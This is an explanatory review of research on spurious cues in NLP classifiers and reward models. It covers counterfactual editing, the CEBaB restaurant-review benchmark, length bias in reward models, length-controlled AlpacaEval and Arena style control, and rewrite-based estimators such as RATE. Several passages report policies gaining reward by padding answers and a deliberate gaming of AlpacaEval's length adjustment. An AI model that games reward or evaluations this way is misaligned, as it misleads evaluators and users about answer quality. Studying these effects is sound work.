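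Incomplete edits can be worse than none if they miss too much of what matters. Let a be the squared length of the part of μᵣ that the edits change, where μᵣ and μₛ each have length 1 and every feature has unit variance given the label. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the ideal model, on data where the spurious features are uninformative. They state that incomplete edits do worse than no edits if a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives an error of 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with them, so edits do worse only if a is below 0.5.

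To test the idea on real edits, Joshi and He took the edits that Kaushik and colleagues had also collected for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and sorted them by type. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 700 unedited examples plus 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with a model trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table's columns show the type of edit in the test set.

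| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits replacing words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits inserting words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Edits replacing phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions raises accuracy by 4 points on insertions and lowers it by 14 on negation. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, lowers accuracy the least. When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit into a training set of fixed size, accuracy rose on MNLI, a more varied collection of sentence pairs. Editing helped more on BoolQ, where a model whose training data included 683 word replacements among 9,427 examples beat the unedited baseline on all five types of edit.

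The edits also strengthened an accidental cue in SNLI. Most original hypotheses with a negation word such as "not" were contradictions, and adding the edited examples raised that share. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis is negated but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edits and 63.3% after training on the same amount of unedited data.

Edits helped on MNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples, and the benefit depended on the model. BERT did about equally well with edits (60.2%) and without them (59.7%), while the stronger RoBERTa did worse with them (70.0%) than without them (73.8%). Huang, Liu and Bowman also found, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), that edited examples improved generalisation, but no more than the same number of new examples,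 which take workers about as long to write. They still recommend edits for evaluation.

These results concern short sentence pairs, where changing one word is often enough. A worker has to change most of the opinions in a film review to reverse it, so the edits probably cover more of what matters. That may be why Kaushik and colleagues found gains on other kinds of review even with BERT. But the objection holds for any set of pairs in which editors favour a few kinds of change, and it applies equally to researchers who augment the training data of reward models.

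Later work has kept the method but relaxed the rule of minimal editing. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make larger, looser changes to reviews, and the resulting classifiers sometimes beat those trained on human edits. *CoBA* (2025) also gives up minimal, label-reversing edits, to address several biases at once, and reports better accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar data. *Target-oriented Multimodal Sentiment Classification with Counterfactual-enhanced Debiasing* (2025) extends augmentation to text with images. Both 2025 papers treat it as established that edited examples make classifiers more robust. The success of looser edits fits Joshi and He's diagnosis, since a larger edit changes more features, but it does not show whether an edited example is more useful than a new one.

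### Restaurant reviews with known effects

Edited pairs can also be used to check other methods. Many techniques are meant to estimate how much a concept, such as food quality, affects a classifier's output, but their users had little to check the estimates against. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) therefore took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to edit them so that one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same. With the edits, the collection has 15,089 texts. Five people checked the aspect in each edited text, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that the edit had achieved its goal. Five people also rated each text overall from one to five stars.

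Changing the food from bad to good in a review raised the human rating by an average of 1.84 stars and the rating predicted by a BERT classifier by 1.90. The figures were 0.98 and 1.42 for service, and 0.93 and 1.27 for ambiance. The classifier had learned the right order of importance but gave service and ambiance more weight than the human raters did, which its accuracy alone would not reveal.

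Abraham and colleagues then scored seven estimation methods by how far their estimates were from the change in the classifier's output between the two versions of each review. Two of the methods were the naive difference and a simple form of matching, which randomly picks a natural review whose four aspects have the values that the edited text should have. For BERT with five ratings, matching had a smaller error than the naive difference in the size of the effect (0.44 against 0.62) and in its direction (0.61 against 0.72). Their errors on a measure that combines size and direction were nearly the same, at 0.81 and 0.82, and random guessing scored 0.94.

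The benchmark scores each review separately, so this does not measure confounding alone. The naive difference gives one estimate for all reviews that undergo the same change, so it would miss the variation between them even if it got the average exactly right. A matched review reflects the particulars of another diner's meal, which would partly cancel out in an average. Matching could therefore be more useful than these scores suggest to an investigator who wants only the average effect.

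Some of the human edits in the answer key change more than they were supposed to. One edit turns "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" into "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" It counts as a change in ambiance from negative to unmentioned, though it reverses the whole verdict and raises the rating from one star to five. In another, a worker who had to add noise to a complaint about "a HOTEL restaurant" wrote "an extremely loud restaurant", which removed the mention of the hotel. Abraham and colleagues also had 176 edits done twice, by different workers. Most of these pairs got ratings within one star of each other. A one-star difference is tolerable when measuring the effect of food, but it is about as large as the whole effect of service.

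### Matching natural reviews instead of editing them

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, used CEBaB to compare edits written by language models with a more refined kind of matching. They asked ChatGPT to edit reviews by changing one aspect and holding the others fixed. For the matching, they trained a network to turn each review into a vector, so that the review with the most similar vector would be the best available substitute for an edit.

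The training uses four kinds of text for each review. Take a review that praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and suppose that the service should become good:

1. A correct edit has the same lobster and decor and a friendly waiter.
2. A valid match is a different natural review that praises the food, the ambiance and the service.
3. A wrong edit changes another aspect, for example by dropping the decor and keeping the rude waiter.
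4. An invalid match is a natural review that differs in the other aspects too.

ChatGPT writes the edits, and small classifiers sort the natural reviews. Training then adjusts the vectors so that the original is most similar to the first kind of text, followed by the second, third and fourth. It does this by minimising a sum of six terms of the form

−log [ Σ₊ e^(s/τ) / ( Σ₊ e^(s/τ) + Σ₋ e^(s/τ) ) ],

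where s is the cosine similarity between the original and another text, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The sum Σ₊ runs over texts that should be closer and Σ₋ over texts that should be further away. Each term covers one pair of kinds, and four kinds make six pairs. To estimate an effect, the algorithm looks only at natural reviews with good service, picks the one most similar to the original, and subtracts the classifier's output for the original from its output for the match. It can also average over the ten best matches.

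The table gives the distance from the effects measured with human edits, averaged over 24 changes of aspect, five classifiers and three measures of distance. The times are for 100 reviews with one substitute each.

| Source of the second text | Error, one text | Error, ten texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 | 84 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 | 252 |
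| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 | 245 |
| Learned matching | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Random review with matching aspects | 0.58 | 0.49 | 1.95 |
| Random review with the new value | 0.66 | 0.54 | – |

Matching is about 900 times faster than ChatGPT, but its error is more than 50% higher. The search itself works well. When Gat and colleagues added the human edits to the pool of candidates, the error fell to 0.09, because the algorithm usually found them. But the pool held only about 730 natural reviews, and few closely matched the original. This is the overlap problem again, and a better measure of similarity does little to solve it. With only natural reviews in the pool, a version of the matching method trained without ChatGPT's edits did practically as well as the full one (0.66 against 0.65 on one measure of distance).

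The comparison favours generated edits in one respect, because it treats human edits as the correct answer. The small model learned from edits by CEBaB's own workers, so if they habitually changed more than the aspect in question, its edits could do the same and score well for it.

Gat and colleagues also prove that edits rank concepts correctly by the size of their average effects, whereas a hidden confounder can make any method that uses only observed texts and outputs rank them wrongly. But the proof assumes that errors in the edits average to zero. Using ten edits instead of one reduces random error, which is why it helped every method in the table, but it cannot remove an off-target change that the rewriter makes every time.

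## Response length: evidence from sampled answers

Researchers have suspected reward models of learning length more often than any other accidental cue. From 2020 onwards, several groups noticed that policies wrote longer answers after training on human preferences. Most of them treated this as a side effect of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, attributed it to the reward models instead, and found that much of the reward a policy gained in training came from writing more. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, cite nine studies, from 2020 to 2026, in which scores correlate with length. The correlation is well established, but some of it may be due to differences in content between longer and shorter answers.

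### Reward gains at a given length

Singhal and colleagues used three collections of preference data. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to general questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical site Stack Exchange, and the preferred answer in each pair is the one with more upvotes. For RLCD, a language model wrote 40,000 pairs of conversational replies under contrasting instructions, such as to be helpful or unhelpful, and the instructions determined which reply counted as better. For each collection, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model and then a policy, both based on Meta's LLaMA-7B, which is small and old by current standards.

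Among eight answers sampled for each prompt, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Each correlation compares answers to the same prompt, so these figures could reflect differences in the answers' content but not differences between prompts.

They then estimated how much reward the policy would have gained without writing longer answers. They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and calculated

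gain at a given length = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × [ mean score after training in group k − mean score before training in group k ],

where nₖ is the number of answers in group k and N is the total. Statisticians call this stratification.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before / after training (tokens) | 100 / 230 | 203 / 257 | 59 / 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at a given length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
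| The same, with a stronger penalty for change | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
| Wins against the untrained policy: learned reward / length-only reward | 58% / 56% | 58% / 59% | 63% / 64% |

On WebGPT, only 2.0% of the reward gain remains when answers of similar length are compared. This figure is uncertain because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it, so Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis with a penalty three times as strong, which kept the policy closer to its starting point. On Stack, answers were already near the maximum length, so the policy had little room to gain reward by writing more.

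A low share can occur even when the reward model does not respond to length. Suppose the invented reward model from the first section has no bonus for length and scores only completeness, and training makes the policy write only long answers, 80% of them complete as before. The average score rises from 0.55 to 0.80. Scores among long answers have not changed, so stratification attributes the whole gain to length, even though length has no effect on the score. But a policy trained on this reward model could also gain by making more of its long answers complete. On WebGPT, the policy gained almost nothing from higher scores among answers of similar length. Either the reward model gave little credit for anything that did not come with length, or the policy did not learn to produce the other things it rewarded.

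### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |,

where L is a target length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Simulated judges, made by prompting OpenAI models, then compared the resulting policy with the untrained one. It won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward, and did about equally well on the other two collections.

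These judges may favour long answers. To check, Singhal and colleagues had the untrained policy write eight answers to each question and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the judges were responding to something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for departing from the original policy discourages repetition and padding, so the policy has to become more descriptive to reach the target. A reward for length alone can therefore improve content, and its near tie with the learned reward does not show that the learned reward measures only length. Because of that near tie, though, a win rate of 58% is weak evidence that a reward model has learned anything more subtle.

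### Changing the training data

Changing the training data comes closer to testing the cause. The longer answer is the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until, at each difference in length, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. Separately, they added mismatched pairs, which label the rejected answer to one question as better than the preferred answer to another. The table gives the correlation between length and score, then accuracy on held-out preferences.

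| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 / 61.5% | 0.55 / 70.0% | 0.67 / 80.0% |
| Balanced by length | −0.13 / 52.6% | −0.09 / 61.9% | 0.62 / 73.1% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 0.35 / 62.5% | 0.37 / 72.6% | 0.43 / 80.0% |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and left a reward model barely better than chance. It is tempting to conclude that the original model had learned little except length. But balancing also distorts the preferences. Suppose that raters care only about content, and that at a given difference in length the longer answer wins a share p of the time. To balance the data, an investigator keeps only a fraction (1 − p)/p of the pairs that the longer answer won. If c is the log odds that the longer answer wins a particular pair, given its content, the log odds among the pairs that remain are

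c − log[ p / (1 − p) ].

The reward model then learns a penalty for length that no rater expressed. If p is 55.7%, the penalty is 0.23, and the longer of two equally good answers wins only 44% of the time. Balancing is roughly the right correction if longer answers win purely because they are longer, but it overcorrects if some of their advantage comes from content. That may be why two of the correlations came out slightly negative. Later evidence also suggests that balancing can overcorrect. Lamparth and colleagues report that when Bu and colleagues (2025) tested length balancing on prompts where annotators favour the longer response, it more than doubled the failure rate.

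The mismatched pairs provide better evidence of a bias. Training on them roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT and reduced it by about a third on the other two collections, with no loss of accuracy, so a good part of the original correlation was not helping the reward model to predict preferences. The WebGPT policy trained this way averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and the judges rated it about as good (49%). On Stack, the policy trained with the balanced data wrote shorter answers than before training, averaging 148 tokens. It beat the normally trained policy in 57% of comparisons, which a bias towards length among the judges cannot explain.

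On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation, so a reward model can favour long answers even when length does not predict the label. Singhal and colleagues found a possible reason. Most pairs were too hard for the reward models, whose few confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly followed length. But the direction of the correlation depends on the task. A reward model trained to prefer harmless answers had a correlation of about −0.3, presumably because a short refusal is often harmless, and training with it did not lengthen answers.

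### Adjusting for length in AlpacaEval

An investigator who can't retrain the evaluator can instead adjust its judgements by regression. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit

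P(judge prefers model m) = σ( θₘ − θ_b + φₘ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) γₓ ),

where Δ is the length of the model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of these differences. The difference θₘ − θ_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline b. The last term allows for instructions that are harder or easier for the baseline, with γₓ as the difficulty of instruction x. The coefficient φₘ is the most that extra length can add to the log odds of winning, since tanh levels off at 1. To get the adjusted win rate, they set Δ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over the instructions.

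The adjustment makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. After adjustment, the win rates ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the win rate of an older GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, from 15.8% to 30.2%.

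The adjusted ranking of models also agreed better with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for a real difference was modest (p = 0.07). The Arena votes in this comparison were not adjusted for length, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo favours long answers more than users do, though users may still care about length.

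Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length adjustment. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but a plain regression put the adjusted rate at 25.9%. The truncated answers lost because they were useless, but they were also short, so the regression attributed the losses to length. Shrinking φₘ towards zero brought the adjusted rate down to 12.2%. Averaging the win rates for longer and shorter answers, a crude stratification, did far worse, since truncation raised that average by 40.8 points.

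### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The operators of Chatbot Arena adopted a similar regression, which they describe in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Their ordinary leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model with one strength β per language model. Style control adds features of the two answers:

P(left answer wins) = σ( β_left − β_right + Σⱼ γⱼ zⱼ ),

where zⱼ is a rescaled version of (left − right)/(left + right) for feature j. Dividing by the sum means that 20 extra tokens count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one. The coefficient γⱼ is the change in the log odds of winning per unit of zⱼ, for given models and other measured features.

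| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the unit is one standard deviation, a coefficient of 0.249 means the longer of two answers from equally strong models wins about 56% of the time. Small differences like this can move a model many places in a crowded ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

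The adjustment is still in use. Arena's *FAQ*, from the company that now runs the site, gives style control as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, which makes it easy to add features. In 2026 Arena released its leaderboard history, which includes the text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking went back to the unadjusted model by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there. In May 2026 Arena added corrections for two biases in votes from a new kind of comparison. Users favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

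Correcting for which side of the screen an answer appears on is fairly safe, because position doesn't affect accuracy. Correcting for length is less safe, because an answer's length and quality can both depend on how thoroughly the model dealt with the question.

### What the adjustment leaves out

The table above shows how leaving a feature out of a regression can distort its results. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 when length is included, so most of the apparent preference for lists was due to the length of the answers that contain them. The coefficient for length must be distorted in the same way if the regression omits something that makes answers both longer and better, such as LMSYS's example of step-by-step reasoning in answers to a hard question. The strengths β don't solve this, because they capture only how good each model is on average, and a model's longest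 answers may also be its most informative.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the regression in April 2025. The coefficient for length hardly changed, at 0.238, and was still far larger than any other. This stability is only mildly reassuring, because neither emoji nor tone measures whether an answer is correct or complete. Both analyses are observational by their own account, and in 2024 LMSYS planned randomised trials of length and formatting.

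Pooling answers to different prompts can also mislead. Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed fitting a smooth curve of score against length and subtracting it from the score. Lamparth and colleagues applied this to five reward models. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the pooled correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models ended up with negative correlations, three of them further from zero than before. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five ended up with positive ones. Best-of-n selection chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt, not the pooled one. For one reward model, the accuracy of the selected answers on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points.

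### Length as a carrier of information

Even with no unmeasured confounders, a regression can estimate the wrong quantity for choosing between models. Suppose judges care only about completeness, and 80% of long answers and 30% of short ones are complete, whichever model writes them. Model A writes long answers 90% of the time and model B 10% of the time, so A gives a complete answer to 75% of questions and B to 35%. A regression of completeness on model and length finds an effect of 0.5 for length and no difference between the models. This correctly describes what would happen if A wrote short answers as often as B, but a user who wants complete answers should choose A.

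Dubois and colleagues recognise that length is a mediator, a step through which a model influences the judge. Adjusting for a mediator removes everything that passes through it, so adjusting for length removes information as well as padding. They call the equal-length comparison a simplifying assumption about what users of the benchmark want. The comparison makes sense for catching models that pad their answers to win, but much less sense for deciding which model is more useful.

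How much this matters depends on how much of long answers' advantage comes from their content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) separates "desirability", meaning properties such as correctness that don't depend on length, from "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. Its experiments include one prompt for trivial details and tangents and another for depth on the core of the question. Both can produce long answers, but only the second is meant to produce useful ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite this work as evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, so part of the correlation is not a bias. They also cite Bu and colleagues for the point that more detail can make an answer more helpful in some contexts.

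A more informative answer can be worse overall. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, who trained a policy to satisfy written grading criteria, most of which rewarded answers for including certain content. In this single training run, judges who did not see the criteria rated the trained policy's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

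The relation between length and reward also depends on how long the answer already is. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens in a reward model without any correction. Lamparth and colleagues consider this consistent with each additional word carrying less information, but a reward model that responded only to length, with diminishing returns, would produce the same curve. The flattening point evidently varies, since Singhal's WebGPT policy gained most of its reward by going from 100 tokens to 230. A single coefficient for length averages over these differences, and one estimated mainly from short answers may overstate how much another hundred words would raise the reward of a long answer.

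## Response length: evidence from rewriting answers twice

Rewriting an answer to a different length avoids the confounding in sampled answers if nothing else changes. But the rewriter is usually a language model, which tends to tidy up the text too. Reber and colleagues developed RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) to correct for this. They told OpenAI's GPT-4o to change only the length of answers, but it also corrected spelling, removed leftover HTML tags and made casual forum posts slightly more formal. A reward model may respond to any of these other changes.

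The correction is to rewrite the answer twice. GPT-4o shortens a long answer and then lengthens it again, so both new versions have its polish. The investigator compares the scores of those two versions and ignores the score of the original.

### The three estimates

Let W be 1 if a text has the feature and 0 if it lacks it, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of text y that sets W to w. The naive difference uses no rewrites and compares the average score of texts that have the feature with the average score of texts that lack it. The other two estimates first compute a difference for each text.

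| Estimate | Text that has the feature | Text that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) |
| Double rewrite | R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) | R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) |

Averaging the middle column gives the effect on the treated, and averaging the last column gives the effect on the untreated. The average treatment effect is the mean of these two effects, weighted by the share of texts in each group. Rewriting texts twice is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to do it for 25,000 film reviews.

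To show why the second rewrite is needed, the researchers scrambled the spelling of 30% of the words in film reviews that begin with a vowel. They then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One review begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scores −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite begins with "Great", has no typos and scores −5.6. A second rewrite restores the opening vowel with "It was great" and still scores −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model heavily penalises opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

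The bias of the single rewrite depends on the direction of the edit. Suppose polishing adds g₁ to the score of texts that have the feature and g₀ to the score of texts that lack it, and that a share p of texts have it. The single-rewrite estimate is too low by g₁ for texts with the feature and too high by g₀ for the others, so the average treatment effect is off by

(1 − p)g₀ − p g₁.

If the groups are the same size and equally untidy, the two errors cancel and one rewrite is enough. In the typo experiment only g₁ is large, so the estimate is too low. If an investigator only adds the feature, as Wang and colleagues mostly did in their search for unknown biases, the estimate includes all of g₀ as a spurious effect.

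### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average and approaches the true effect as the number of texts grows. They describe a text by the feature W, properties Z that rewriting doesn't change (such as topic and language), and properties ξ that rewriting may change (such as grammar and wording).

1. Each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the feature.
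2. The score is a sum R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ), so the off-target properties add or subtract the same amount whatever W and Z are.

Take a text that has the feature. Let ξ′ be the off-target properties after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. The expected difference between the two rewrites is

R₁(x, 1, Z) + E[R₂(x, ξ″)] − R₁(x, 0, Z) − E[R₂(x, ξ′)].

The two expectations are equal by the first assumption, so they cancel and leave R₁(x, 1, Z) − R₁(x, 0, Z). By the second assumption, this is the difference a perfect edit of the original would have produced. The same argument applies to texts that lack the feature.

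The proof requires only a weaker version of the first assumption. In one printed example, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence of a misspelled review and left words like "ealry" in the rest, so the wording after the rewrite clearly depended on the original. But both rewrites kept the same misspellings and scored almost the same (0.0618 and 0.0620, against 0.0520 for the original). Incomplete polishing biases the double-rewrite estimate only if the second rewrite continues it. Suppose typos lower the score by 2.0 points and each rewrite removes half of those remaining, so the penalty falls to 1.0 and then to 0.5. For a text with the feature, the double-rewrite estimate is then 0.5 too high, while the single-rewrite estimate is 1.0 too low.

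### Cases in which they do not cancel

The first assumption is hard to meet for length, because changing an answer's length can also change how many facts it contains. If a reward model gives 0.1 per fact and ignores length, a short answer with four facts scores 0.4. The rewriter lengthens it by adding two facts, which raises the score to 0.6, then shortens it by deleting two, which returns the score to 0.4. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is 0.2, although length has no effect on the score. More rewriting wouldn't help, because each rewrite changes the number of facts along with the length.

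Some real edits for sentiment have the same fault. One answer lists what a degree in criminal justice enables graduates to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable", which made the answer false. The reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when the second rewrite made the answer positive again. The double-rewrite estimate of the effect of positive sentiment is therefore 0.070, but much of that may be because the reward model scores true answers higher.

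A different problem arises when the second rewrite can't undo the first. A user asked for hits from the early 2000s, and the original answer named five songs with their chart positions. GPT-4o made it unhelpful by reducing it to "Here are some songs from the 2000s." Asked to make that more helpful, it wrote a friendlier introduction but didn't restore the songs. The original answer scored 0.102, the first rewrite 0.059 and the second 0.068. The single-rewrite estimate for helpfulness is therefore 0.043, while the double-rewrite estimate is 0.009 because it compares two useless answers.

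For length, by contrast, this kind of loss can be harmless. If shortening an answer deletes two facts and lengthening it again only adds padding, both rewrites contain the same facts, so the double-rewrite estimate correctly isolates the effect of the padding.

The second assumption fails if the reward model treats off-target properties differently depending on the feature. Suppose it gives long answers a bonus of 0.2 but subtracts 1.0 for typos in long answers only. A policy whose answers all contain typos would lose 0.8 by writing more. GPT-4o removes the typos whether it lengthens or shortens an answer, so the double-rewrite estimate is +0.2. That estimate is correct for text in GPT-4o's style but not for the policy under study, because both texts in the comparison are off-policy for any policy that doesn't write like the rewriter.

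Other researchers check individual edits instead of cancelling their average error. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a training method that shortens answers by cutting redundant text while keeping the main answer. The method discards a shortened version that shares too few words with the original or, in some subject areas, loses any of its numbers. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), two language models grade rewrites of 50 response pairs from 1 to 10 for how well they change the target feature and preserve the rest. One of the two, GPT-5-mini, also wrote the rewrites, and the second judge is meant to reduce dependence on it. Such checks could have caught the missing songs. They are less useful against slight polishing, which can pass every check and still shift all the differences in the same direction, so screening and double rewriting complement each other.

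### Tests with known answers

In the typo experiment, Reber and colleagues varied the share of misspelled words. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as typos became more common, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

For a second test, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, which also turns a text into a number but should respond little to length. They built a series of datasets from film reviews, each containing 9,374 reviews. Half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long in the first dataset, while in the last all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short. The naive difference for length grew steeply along the series because it increasingly measured sentiment. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

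These are good tests of whether double rewriting removes the effects of polish and confounding, but not of whether it can separate length from added facts. Changing the first word of a review adds no facts, and the facts that lengthening adds have little effect on a sentiment classifier's score. In a third test, with a general reward model, Reber and colleagues varied how often complex answers were also helpful. RATE's estimate again stayed constant while the naive difference changed. Because the true effect is unknown in this case, the test can't rule out that the estimate is wrong by a constant amount.

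### Results for real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark of how often such models pick the better response. The naive difference was much larger than RATE's estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. One of the models, from NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of an earlier model, FsfairX, including a bias towards length. RATE's estimates suggest the improvement on length was smaller than it first appears, and that the new model may penalise complexity instead. Reber and colleagues concluded that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact of bias in naive evaluations."

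The gap for helpfulness may simply be due to failed rewrites. Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples, seven of which start from a helpful text. Across those seven, the single-rewrite estimate averages 0.038 and the double-rewrite estimate is practically zero. In three of them, the second rewrite, which was meant to restore helpfulness, scored lower than the unhelpful text. In one example, the first rewrite reduced a summary of treatments for anxiety to "There are pills and talking", and the second asked what help the user needed with pills. Another text got exactly the same score all three times, evidently because GPT-4o had not changed it. Seven texts are too few for a reliable average, but if failures like these are common, RATE will underestimate the effect of helpfulness.

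The eight random examples for length, taken from forum explanations of everyday questions, show what the correction removes. The table gives average scores from one reward model, with four texts in each row.

| Starting text | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.029 | 0.004 |
| Long | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

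Lengthening the short answers raised their scores by 0.029, and shortening them again lowered the scores by only 0.004, so most of the gain did not depend on the final length. Some of the gain clearly came from polish, since one original starts without a capital letter and repeats a word in "the very first first person shooters". Some may also have come from content that GPT-4o added in the first rewrite and kept in the second. For example, another original lists the advantages of solid-state drives in note form. GPT-4o's long version explained them, and its short version kept part of the explanation, such as the comparison with older hard drives.

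The long answers, by contrast, scored 0.009 lower on average after being shortened, and lengthening them again recovered none of the loss. If a round trip changed only the polish, and the two groups started out equally untidy, both should gain equally. The long originals may have been better written, or shortening may have removed content that lengthening didn't restore. Comparing a text with its own round trip is a useful check on the rewriter, because a large change means that the edits altered something besides the feature. Reber and colleagues thank Nikolaos Ignatiadis for suggesting this check.

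RATE's estimate for length is therefore probably close to the effect of wordiness. In one printed example, rewriting lengthens an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching from about 70 words to nearly 120 without adding any facts, then shortens it to fewer than 60. The three versions score 0.113, 0.127 and 0.138, in that order, so the shortest scores highest. The single-rewrite estimate is +0.013 and the double-rewrite estimate is −0.011.

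### Varying length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made the distinction between length and content explicit. They sorted responses into five groups by length, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, and used GPT-4o-mini to create two kinds of edit:

- Content-fixed edits move a response to another length group while keeping its meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler sentences, repeating points, paraphrasing, or turning prose into a list.
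- Length-fixed edits keep a response in its group but change its content, for example by removing details or substituting other facts.

Longer here means padded, and a request for padding is more specific than Reber and colleagues' request for a longer answer.

To diagnose length bias, Kim and colleagues tested whether changing a response's length reversed a reward model's preference. When the model preferred a longer response A to a shorter response B, they shortened A to B's length or lengthened B to A's. They counted a pair as biased if more than half of its edited versions reversed the preference. Of 49,861 pairs, 23,651 (47.4%) met this criterion. In most pairs, either nearly all the edits reversed the preference or almost none did.

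That percentage applies only to pairs in which the response labelled as better was longer and the two lengths fell into different groups. Kim and colleagues drew these pairs from a collection of 699,000, about a third of which qualified. They scored the responses with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model from 2023.

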